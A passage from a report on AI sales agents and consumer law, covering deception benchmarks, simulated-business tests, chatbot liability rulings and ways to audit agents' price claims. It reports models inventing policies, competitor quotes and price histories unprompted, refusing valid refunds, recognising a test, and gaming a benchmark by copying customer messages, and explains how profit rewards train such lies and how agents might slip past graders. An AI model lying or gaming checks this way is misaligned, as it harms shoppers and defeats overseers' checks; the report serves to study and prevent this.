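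Longer reasoning helps some buyers. Takenami and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before answering. One, QwQ, lost less to a high opening offer than its base model, Qwen2.5, and lost nothing when warned. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o, and with one it lost about two-thirds as much. These models are now old, and nobody has repeated the anchoring experiments on current ones, but the evidence that GPT-5.4 gets a small share of the available gain suggests that newer buyers still bargain poorly.

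A buyer's agent may also be steered by its own user's budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models bargaining over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, four of the nine sometimes paid more than retail. Often the seller had asked about the budget, and the buyer had revealed it despite instructions to do so only if necessary. The seller then made offers near that figure. Buyers with larger budgets also generally won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst averages. A spending limit may therefore raise the price the agent pays, even though it caps what the shopper can spend.

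The agents' quality also mattered, and more for sellers. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers using weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer and the weak GPT-3.5 the seller, the seller earned 14% less.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI customers dealt with many AI businesses. The customers tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than better quality did. A seller that responds first to customers like these doesn't need a false "was" price to win the sale.

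### False claims that nobody ordered

The best test of whether AI sellers lie for profit uses customer service cases. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a set of 112 cases including retail refunds, subscription cancellations and billing disputes. A written rule from a legal source or a retailer's policy settles each case. The customer is entitled to what they ask for in 64 of the cases.

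Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question, such as whether this customer was owed a refund to the original payment card. They scored only the conversations in which it had answered correctly, so ignorance of the entitlement could not explain a false denial. After the question, they gave the model a private business reason to keep the money, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a simulated customer. When the model lied, it typically invented a policy, such as one excluding opened packages from card refunds. In a separate condition, the researchers told the model to deny the entitlement and make up a reason.

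The table gives results for six of the 18 models with a distrustful customer.

| Model | Lied with only a business incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18, the average was about 24% with an incentive and 69% with an instruction. Newer models were not reliably more honest. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both lied more often than their predecessors. Results from old models may therefore understate the problem as easily as overstate it.

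Models lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones, but their lies succeeded more often with trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, 58% of lies to a trusting customer succeeded, compared with 18% of lies to a distrustful one. The customer was a model with a programmed level of trust, so these percentages are weak evidence about real people. The cases also don't include false discounts. But if a model invents a returns policy to save its employer money, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more careful about stating last month's price accurately.

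In a separate experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers with sales pitches based on real product descriptions. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original model didn't mention what a phone case was made of. One trained version praised its "high-quality materials", and another made up the claim that it was silicone. Consumer law often tolerates vague praise like "high-quality materials", but the silicone claim is a false statement of fact.

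Sellers who know more than their customers, such as mechanics, can also cheat by providing a cheap service and charging for an expensive one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market in which experts could do this. When the market's rules did not prevent it, models with no stated objective always planned to overcharge, as did models told to act in their own interest.

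### Lying in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has the longest series of results on current models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and deals with complaints. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, which is blunter than most retailers would write.

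| Model | Report | Price claims to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Invented quotes from others |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Quoted real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Falsely claimed a lower competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Invented competitors' quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Invented price histories |

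The details come from Andon Labs' own posts, including *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An invented price history is clearly a false reference price, but consumer law would not apply here because the model was the buyer and the target was a simulated business. The tests show that current models can make such claims without being asked to, but they don't show that models make them to shoppers.

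Some shoppers did lose out on refunds. Claude Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none, while GPT-5.5 refunded everyone. Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic.

Agents that lied did not clearly earn more money. GPT-5.5 was honest with suppliers and customers, and still beat Claude Opus 4.7 when the two competed. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, but their average balances ranged from $9,235 to $14,428. Opus 5.5, the one that calculated fake price histories, finished last. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor and earned less. There are too few runs, and too many other differences between the models, to tell how much money honesty costs.

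### How a profit target turns into a false claim

Suppose the sofa retailer trains its agent on practice conversations and scores each one by profit. The sofa sells for 900 and the retailer can accept 800, so it counts each sale as a profit of 100.

1. The agent tries different wordings. In some chats it writes "The price is 900", and in others "It normally sells for 1,200, but I can do 900."
2. The first wording persuades 30 shoppers in 100 to buy and the second persuades 36, so they earn 30 and 36 per chat on average.
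3. The training method compares each result with the overall average of 33. The honest wording scores 3 below it and the false one 3 above.
4. The method makes the false wording more likely in the next round and the honest one less likely.
5. After many rounds, the agent uses the false claim routinely. The retailer sees only that sales have improved.

The agent was scored on profit and not on truthfulness, so it lied even though nobody had instructed it to, and it need not have any idea of deceiving people. *EvoEmo* (2025), which evolved emotional bargaining styles by keeping those that earned most, explains its manipulative sellers in much the same way. The sellers were rewarded for higher prices, faced little or no penalty for how they got them, and bargained with buyers who were not perfectly rational.

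A penalty can remove the incentive to lie. If a checker catches a false claim with probability *q* and deducts *F* from the score, lying lowers the agent's expected score once *qF* exceeds the 6 points the lie gains. With a deduction of 60, catching just over one false claim in ten is enough. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) includes a similar calculation for sellers who pass off poor goods as good ones. Cheating earns them 6 instead of 4, but a penalty of 8 makes cheating unprofitable if it is applied more than a quarter of the time.

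Liu and colleagues' AI buyer shows how closely an agent's learned behavior follows its reward. The reward penalized offers above the budget, and the share of negotiations with such offers fell from about 10% to 0.1%. The agent also learned to bluff, which the reward did not penalize.

Training for profit doesn't always have this effect. In KnownLieBench, lying did not increase by more than chance would explain when models were trained on rewards that favoured the company, though the training runs were small and the models already lied before training. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* also found that, in markets where bad ratings carried no penalty, its AI sellers cheated less often than pure profit-seekers would have.

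A prompt can lead a model to make false claims without further training, as the business incentives in KnownLieBench did. This is probably because language models learn from human writing, in which people trying hard to close a sale often mention rival bids and expiring offers, so a profit goal makes the model likely to write similar text. This explanation is harder to test than the one based on further training, because nobody can watch the habit form step by step.

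An agent can also state a false price without a profit motive. If a shopper asks what the sofa cost in March and the agent has no access to the price records, it may make up a plausible number. The shopper would be just as misled, but the remedy would be to give the agent access to the records, since changing its incentives would achieve little.

### AI sellers and human customers

Researchers have less evidence about how AI persuades people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 people choose a book using either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with an AI system. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61% of the time when the AI system tried to persuade them and 22% of the time when the search engine only placed sponsored books prominently. Labelling the books as sponsored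 made no significant difference, and most people did not notice the steering.

This is strong evidence that a conversation can change which products people buy. The experiment did not test how much they would pay, or whether a false former price works better in a chat than on a label.

Tests of dark patterns in chatbots have mostly left out shopping. Esben Kran and colleagues put 660 prompts to 14 models for *DarkBench* (2025) and found dark patterns in 48% of the responses on average. The categories included favouring the developer's own products and trying to keep the user talking, but not hidden fees or false discounts.

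In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods, and the shop lost money, which is the opposite of what a regulator might fear. By August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven vending machines at AI and related businesses, with agents choosing the stock and setting the prices. People who work at such companies know they are dealing with an experiment and enjoy trying to break it, so they are poor stand-ins for ordinary consumers.

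In its Project Deal experiment (2026), Anthropic also let Claude agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. People with a stronger model got better prices, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This fits the simulated results of Zhu and colleagues, and suggests that customer complaints would be a poor way to detect when an AI seller had out-bargained its customers.

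Newer trials reach the general public but have few customers so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise and run their own online businesses. As of early December 2026, one business, which sells a Santa-themed service, had lost $177 and made four sales, too few to estimate a rate of misleading claims.

### Simulated lies and actual breaches

Even a good simulation can mislead if the model recognises it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Vending-Bench 2, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was in a test and recalled the paper describing it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and questioned whether its trading partners were real. It could have behaved better than usual because it expected to be assessed, or worse because it assumed nobody would be hurt.

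A lie in an experiment is not necessarily a breach of consumer law. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) draws a distinction close to one in law. It classifies a demonstrably false claim as deception, and artificial urgency or guilt-tripping without such a claim as manipulation. It also classifies charging a desperate rival a high price as manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in Andon Labs' simulation when it sold chocolate bars to struggling competitors at a large markup, Futurism reported. Ordinary consumer law largely does not cover that sale, because both parties were businesses.

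*Moloch's Bargain* bases its check for misrepresentation on Section 5 of the FTC Act. The check flags pitches that might be unlawful, but legal deception also depends on whether a reasonable consumer would be misled and whether the claim is likely to affect their decision. KnownLieBench takes its cases from written rules and records whether the model lied about them, a narrower question than whether the company broke the law.

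None of these experiments tests whether an AI seller with a price history makes "was" claims that comply with the EU's 30-day rule, or counts how often its first quote leaves out a mandatory fee. Both behaviors would be easier to score than manipulation. The evidence that AI agents break pricing rules is indirect so far. Many agents make false claims for gain, and the rules forbid some of those claims.

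### What reduces the behaviour

Instructions can have a large effect on how AI agents sell. In the simulated market for expert services, telling the seller to care about the customer's interests eliminated the fraud. A liability rule also ended under-treatment, but in experiments of this kind such a rule usually works by removing the option to under-treat, so the result doesn't show that a model would obey a law it could break. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 noted that fixing prices might violate US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

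*Moloch's Bargain* found that an instruction to be truthful is weaker when training works against it. If a retailer tells its agent in the prompt to be honest but trains it only to increase sales, the training may override the instruction.

Training for honesty works better. In KnownLieBench, training models on the most honest of several responses they had produced significantly reduced lying under a business incentive. Training that graded models on deception did not make them lie more often under an incentive, but it made the lies they told in ordinary conversations more successful. A retailer that monitored only the number of false statements could miss this.

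Improvements in honesty may not carry over from one model to the next. Andon Labs found none of the earlier deceptive tactics in Claude Opus 4.8, but within two weeks it found Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a rival's quote. If a retailer's agent runs on another company's model, it could pass every honesty check one month and fail the next after a routine upgrade, even if the retailer hasn't changed the agent's instructions.

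## Who is responsible for what a sales agent says

Some models make false claims that nobody asked for. Nobody can fine or sue a model, so the law has to attribute the claim to a person or company. Suppose the retailer has never charged more than £700 for the sofa, but its AI agent, without instruction, tells a shopper that it "was £1,000". Regulators and courts have mostly treated statements like this as the business's own.

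### The CMA's guidance

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

The CMA expects that, before launching an agent, a business will give it the data it needs, prompt it not to mislead customers by what it says or leaves out, and test it. A business that buys an agent should check that the supplier has done this. Once the agent is in use, people with suitable experience should regularly review its conversations. If it gives unlawful answers, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflows, especially if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable people.

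The guidance on prices matches the law for any other sales channel. Prices in marketing material should include all unavoidable charges, price reductions should be genuine, and an agent that handles customer queries must answer questions about prices accurately. The business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

Following this advice does not excuse a breach. The CMA repeats that the business is ultimately responsible if its agent does something illegal. Monitoring can miss many violations. If an agent holds 10,000 chats a day and invents a former price in 1% of them, a reviewer who reads 50 at random each day has about a 40% chance of finding a false claim on the first day. The chance rises to 97% after a week, but by then the agent has made about 700 false claims.

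### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could still claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The message linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week and got no refund.

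Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

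Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on, so the case does not show whether evidence of careful testing, or a clear disclaimer, would have helped. The Civil Resolution Tribunal measured the loss as the difference between the price paid and the market value. Moffatt could prove a loss because Air Canada did sell a cheaper fare. Under this measure, as in California, a buyer misled by a false discount would get nothing if the product was worth what they paid.

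### The Hamm ruling

In 2026 a German court held a company responsible for what its chatbot said, without having to find that the company had been careless. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose website chatbot described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification.

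Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers did not result from a human decision. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm replied that the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could control it. Aesthetify had demonstrated this control after the association complained, by stopping the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court considered it irrelevant that an outside firm had built the chatbot or that, according to Aesthetify, the firm had trained it only on accurate text from the website.

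Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the company would be unlikely to have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted chatbots.

The court said that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test based on carelessness, because patients could be expected to ask about qualifications. A retailer would find it even harder to claim that it had not expected shoppers to ask about prices. The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, such as "This used to be £1,000, didn't it?"

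The German law firm Härting reads the ruling as depending on the company's influence over the system. A retailer that rents an agent it cannot configure might therefore argue that its case is different, though it still chose to put that agent on its site. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* reported that no similar case seemed to have been decided in the United States, but described signs that courts were in effect making companies strictly liable for their own chatbots.

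### Discounts the retailer never approved

An agent can also promise a real discount without permission. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, in which a chat assistant invented an 80% discount and a customer then placed an order for more than £8,000.

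Contract law determines whether the customer can hold the business to the price the agent quoted. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, an agent's promise binds a business if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized to make it. Letting an agent quote prices on a sales page seems to meet that test. A shopper could easily believe that a 10% discount was authorized, but an 80% discount is more doubtful. A buyer who knows that a price is a mistake generally cannot enforce it.

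Consumer law may apply even if there is no contract. If the agent offers the sofa for £400 and the retailer refuses to honour the offer, the shopper has received false information about the price. If a shopper has already bought the sofa because of an invented "was £1,000" price, there is a contract, and under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* a breach of the ban on unfair practices does not by itself make it void.

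### Which liabilities require fault

Nobody at the retailer intended or knew about the false £1,000 claim, so the retailer's liability depends on whether the law requires a guilty state of mind.

| Type of liability | Must someone prove fault? |
|---|---|
| EU order to stop a misleading practice | No |
| UK ban on unfair practices | No |
| UK crime of misleading consumers or omitting the total price | No, but the business can prove due diligence |
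| UK crime of breaching professional diligence | Yes, knowledge or recklessness |
| FTC order to stop a deceptive practice | No |
| US civil penalty for breaching an FTC rule | Yes, knowledge |
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Yes, carelessness |

In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the European Court of Justice considered a Hungarian cable company that gave one customer the wrong dates for a billing period, a mistake that cost the customer 5,243 forints. The Court held that one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not mean to mislead and the customer could have found the right dates elsewhere. An agent that invents a price in a single chat could therefore put the retailer in breach.

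In a British criminal case, a retailer can use the due diligence defence if it proves both that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident, another person or some other cause beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. Proving that it took those precautions would be difficult if it had never connected the agent to its price records, or had trained it only to increase sales. Published tests show that some models lie for an employer's benefit without being told to, so a retailer could not easily argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

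The crime of breaching professional diligence requires knowledge or recklessness, but the DMCC Act treats a trader as reckless if it fails to consider whether its practice meets the standard. This could include a retailer that launched an agent without considering that question.

If every penalty required knowledge, a retailer would have a reason not to read its agent's chats. Strict liability removes that reason, but it also holds careful retailers responsible for rare errors. The European Court of Justice partly addressed this concern by allowing national authorities to consider frequency, intention and harm when they set a penalty. Similarly, the Hamm order required Aesthetify to stop whether or not it was at fault, but the company faces a fine of up to €250,000 for a further breach only if it is to blame.

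### Developers and shopping platforms

The company that built the agent may also be liable. Under the DMCC Act, if a trader's offence is due to someone else's act or omission, that person commits the offence too, even if they are not a trader. Prosecutors can charge that person without charging the retailer, and they can be convicted even if the retailer succeeds with a due diligence defence.

A developer might be liable on this basis if it promised that its agent would quote only recorded prices and then supplied one that invented prices. The prosecution would have to show that the developer caused the offence, which is hard when the underlying model, the retailer's prompt and later sales training may all have contributed. The developer could also plead due diligence. If the developer operates the agent for the retailer instead of only licensing the software, it may count as a trader itself,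 because the definition includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf.

According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California statute, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Shopping platforms can be liable for their own statements about other companies' goods, since promoting another trader's product is a commercial practice under the DMCC Act. General chatbots may quote prices that shops never posted, according to research described in The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). If a platform's assistant makes up "was £1,000" for a sofa, the retailer has not made that claim. British law gives publishers a defence to criminal charges over advertisements that they receive in the ordinary course of business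 and have no reason to suspect, but a platform would struggle to use this defence if its own software wrote the claim.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. Google plans to challenge the ruling and says the case concerns isolated errors, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). After *UPC*, arguing that the errors were isolated would be a poor defence to a claim under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

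China's Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient when it dismissed a claim against an AI developer in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that a user, Liang, sued after the developer's system invented a university campus and offered compensation if it was wrong. The court held that AI cannot make legally binding promises by itself, and that the developer had not authorised the system to make them on its behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG calls the court's approach fault-based. The case differs from a retail sale because the system was answering a question about someone else's university, whereas a retailer uses its agent to quote its own prices to shoppers.

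### When the buyer also uses an agent

Suppose a shopper tells a buyer's agent to choose a comfortable sofa for under £800 and pay for it. The retailer's agent claims that a £700 sofa "was £1,000". The buyer's agent picks it over a better one at £680, and the shopper sees only the receipt.

The test for misleading actions depends on a transactional decision, which the DMCC Act defines as one "made by a consumer", and a consumer must be an individual. The retailer could argue that the shopper's only decision was to delegate, before anyone mentioned £1,000. An enforcer could answer that the shopper decided to buy the sofa through software, just as the retailer sold it through software. This answer is fairer, but the Act's wording gives the retailer some support, because it expressly includes those acting on someone's behalf only in its definition of a trader, not in its definition of a consumer.

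The rule on total prices has a similar weakness. It applies only to an invitation to purchase, which must give information "to a consumer". A retailer that sent an incomplete price only to software could argue that it had made no invitation to purchase.

The average-consumer test is also hard to apply when a buyer uses an AI agent. If courts imagined a person reading the messages, they would miss tricks that work only on software, such as web page text that is shown to AI agents but hidden from people. They could instead imagine an average buyer's agent, but that standard would change with every new generation of models. Such an agent might notice every fee, but experiments with AI buyers suggest that it might still pay more after a high opening price.

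The DMCC Act's rule on practices directed at a particular group could let a court treat the average consumer as a human shopper, even when an agent reads the retailer's messages. A retailer that writes messages for buyers' agents is arguably directing them at people who shop through agents, so a court could ask what an average member of that group would probably end up buying. Vulnerable shoppers would be harder to protect. Malloch and Rust (2026) point out in *Custobots and consumer law* that agents could make their users anonymous. A seller that knows nothing about the shopper can more easily say that it could not have foreseen a vulnerability.

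It is also unclear whether a disclosure that only software reads informs the consumer. Read literally, the DMCC Act's rule against putting information where the consumer is unlikely to see it would cover a total price that the retailer sent to the buyer's agent but the agent never passed on. But sellers do not control what a buyer's agent reports, so it makes more sense to ask whether the agent could use the information for the shopper. An agent can easily compare a £97 lamp with a £95 one. A notice that the retailer set the price from the shopper's past purchases is less useful, unless the agent knows whether the shopper objects to such pricing.

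Asking the shopper to confirm the purchase would return the decision to a person, if the request included the total price and any claim that influenced the agent's choice. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA suggests mandatory confirmation for a personal shopping agent's high-risk actions, detailed logs, and clear liability when the agent exceeds the customer's instructions. If the agent spent £1,200 despite the £800 limit, its provider would be a more natural defendant than a retailer that had quoted its price honestly.

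### Whether the law needs to change

The CMA considers existing consumer and competition law "a strong foundation" and does not want sweeping new regulation. The courts in British Columbia and Hamm support this view, since both decided sales chatbot cases without a law written for AI. But the CMA also says in the same research paper that AI agents raise questions about whether current protections are fit for purpose. Malloch and Rust ask whether the tests for the average consumer and transactional decisions will still be appropriate when software deals with software.

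Existing law seems adequate for attributing a sales agent's statements to the retailer. The gaps are mainly on the buyer's side, and Britain could close many of them by extending "transactional decision" to choices that software makes for a consumer. Ministers cannot change that definition by regulation under the DMCC Act, so Parliament would probably have to legislate. Ministers can, however, add to the list of banned practices with Parliament's approval, and could use this power to ban giving false price information to a consumer's software. The average consumer test would not apply to that ban. Breaking it would not be a crime, because the Act excludes practices added in this way from its criminal offences.

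## Turning the legal rules into tests for AI agents

A retailer that is responsible for everything its agent writes needs to catch false prices before a regulator does. If the agent holds 10,000 chats a day and a lawyer needs five minutes to read each one, the retailer would need about 100 lawyers to read them all. Software could check the chats far more cheaply, but only against rules that someone can write as tests.

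### What makes a rule testable

A legal rule makes a good test if it meets three conditions:

1. someone has recorded the facts it depends on;
2. a program can compute the answer, or people who judge it separately usually agree;
3. the test still works after a developer has trained an agent to pass it.

The duty to state a lamp's total price easily meets the first two conditions. The retailer knows every charge, so a program can add them up and compare the £97 total with the agent's quote. It is much harder to test whether an agent wore a shopper down until they bought a damage plan. The log contains the agent's five requests, but nobody knows whether that shopper would have bought the plan after one request.

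The third condition matters because training rewards whatever passes the test. Suppose the retailer deducts points each time its agent writes "£80" for the lamp. The agent may learn to quote £97, or to write "eighty quid", which a program searching for a pound sign would miss.

Scores can be misleading even when nobody has trained a model to beat them. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) scored eight language models on whether they brought sales conversations to a safe end without breaking a serious rule. Qwen3-8B, a small model, at first had the highest score, 21.4%. But in every conversation it had apparently ended safely, its final message was a word-for-word copy of something the customer had written. Its score fell to 3.0% when the researchers stopped giving credit for copied messages unless system records confirmed a completed action.

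### Checks on conversation logs

To check a log, a language model can first list every price claim, with the product, the amount, the time and what the number is supposed to represent. Ordinary code then compares each entry with the retailer's records. The model may misread a sentence, so people need to review a sample of its lists.

| Check | Records needed | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Daily prices, sales, evidence of rivals' prices | A stated former or market price breaks the local rule |
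| Total price | Fees, delivery rates, basket, any known address | It quotes a price without the unavoidable total |
| Truth | Stock, offer dates, orders, the agent's price limit | A claim contradicts the records |

The reference-price check is simplest in the EU. The code finds the lowest price in the 30 days before the reduction and rejects any higher "was" price. If a sofa's lowest price in that period was €700 and it now costs €630, the agent may announce a reduction of at most 10%. Britain and Australia have no fixed period, so the retailer has to choose its own threshold, such as 12 weeks at the higher price. That threshold is the retailer's best guess about the law, so a claim that passes could still be unlawful. If the agent calls the product "a £1,000 sofa", the code should reject the claim unless the retailer has evidence of other shops' prices.

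For the total-price check, the log must show what the agent could have known when it quoted each price. A quote of £97 for the lamp may be acceptable in the second message, but if the shopper gives a Scottish island postcode in the third, the same quote is too low in the fourth because delivery there costs £10 more. The code also needs the contents of the basket, because some fees apply once per order.

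The truth check compares a claim such as "only two left" with the stock at that minute. It can test "this price ends tonight" only by comparing the price the next day. If the agent says it "cannot go below 950" when its limit is 800, the check will flag the statement, although the law on such bluffs is unsettled. A cautious retailer could forbid its agent to discuss price limits.

A true but selective claim is harder to catch. "Others paid 1,100 this week" passes a test for truth if two buyers paid that, even if eight others paid 900. The retailer could instead require any claim about what other buyers paid to match the median price, which would rule out this one.

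All of these checks rely on records that the retailer controls. If the retailer can edit the price history after a complaint, passing the checks doesn't show that it followed the rules, so an enforcer needs logs and price records with reliable dates.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no breach. If the agent's true breach rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

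(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 breaches in a million conversations.

| Test conversations with no breach | Highest likely breach rate | Breaches this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
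| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Qin and Zhao's main results come from 912 conversations per model, but these are 48 variations on each of 19 scenarios. If an agent behaved the same way in every version of a scenario, 912 clean results would be no more informative to the retailer than 19, and would rule out only breach rates above about 15%. Qin and Zhao allow for this by calculating their uncertainty from the 19 scenarios.

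The tests also have to resemble real sales, including rare ones. If one shopper in 5,000 lives on a Scottish island, a random sample of 3,000 shoppers has a 55% chance of containing no islanders, so an agent that always left out their delivery surcharge could easily pass. The retailer should test that case separately.

Testing many versions of an agent raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. An agent that breaches the rules in 0.1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-conversation test. If a developer tries 20 versions that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on new conversations.

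*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) shows how these limits apply in practice. It reports a trial across 100 websites that compared a commercial sales agent called Javo with one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo. Auditors read a sample of 2,000 chats from each agent, along with any that software had flagged or customers had complained about. They found three unauthorised offers by the GPT-5.2 agent and none by Javo.

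Finding no unauthorised offers in a sample of 2,000 conversations is, by itself, consistent with up to about 680 in Javo's 452,000 conversations, though the flagged chats make that many unlikely. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is weak evidence because, even if both agents were equally likely to make unauthorised offers, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three came from the GPT-5.2 agent.

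### Substitutes for a manipulation record

No company record shows what a shopper would have bought without pressure. A retailer can still estimate the average effect of pressure without having to define manipulation. It could randomly assign shoppers to an agent that offers the damage plan once or to one that offers it up to five times, then compare sales.

The comparison would show that repeated offers changed what people bought, but a clear explanation of the plan might do the same. The retailer could check whether buyers were worse off by counting how many later changed their minds. In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent, and customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without it. This is some evidence that Javo did not win sales by pushing people into purchases they regretted. Similar cancellation rates would be weaker evidence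 for a £15 damage plan, because few people would bother to cancel one.

Controlled comparisons also need many shoppers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in damage plan sales from 8% to 10%, the retailer needs about 3,200 shoppers in each group. A shop with 200 chats a day would take about a month to fill both groups, and during that time half its customers would face the tactic it was worried about.

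Human graders, or another language model, could read the chats instead. People often disagree about what counts as manipulation, but are more likely to agree on whether an agent offered the plan again after a refusal. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, 2026) measures how well models sell phones to reluctant simulated buyers. It supplements a model's grades with a human assessment of 50 cases and reports an agreement score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is fairly good for a small sample, but selling skill is probably easier to judge than manipulation.

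Even an accurate grader raises many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chats are manipulative, and a grader flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 90 manipulative chats and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If the retailer then trains its agent to avoid flags, the agent may learn kinds of manipulation that the grader misses. In KnownLieBench, models graded on deception told more successful lies in ordinary conversations.

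A retailer can also limit its agent's data access and sales tactics. Without access to purchase records, the agent cannot use them to estimate how much a shopper would pay, and an auditor can confirm the restriction from the system's access settings. The retailer could allow the agent to offer each optional extra only once, which anyone can check by counting the offers in a log.

These limits have gaps too. If a shopper mentions in the chat that their only lamp broke the night before an exam, an agent that may offer the plan only once could still use that by asking what they would do if the new lamp fell. A strict limit can also stop the agent from helpfully mentioning the plan again after the shopper learns that the lamp is glass.

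### Letting a verified system supply the price

A retailer can also prevent some false prices instead of counting them afterwards. One way is to stop the agent from writing prices at all:

1. The shopper asks what the lamp costs.
2. The agent sends the product, basket and any known postcode to a pricing system.
3. The system returns the £97 total and, if the price history supports one, a former price.
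4. The agent writes a reply with a blank for each price, and the system fills in the blanks.
5. A filter blocks the message if the agent has added a price of its own.

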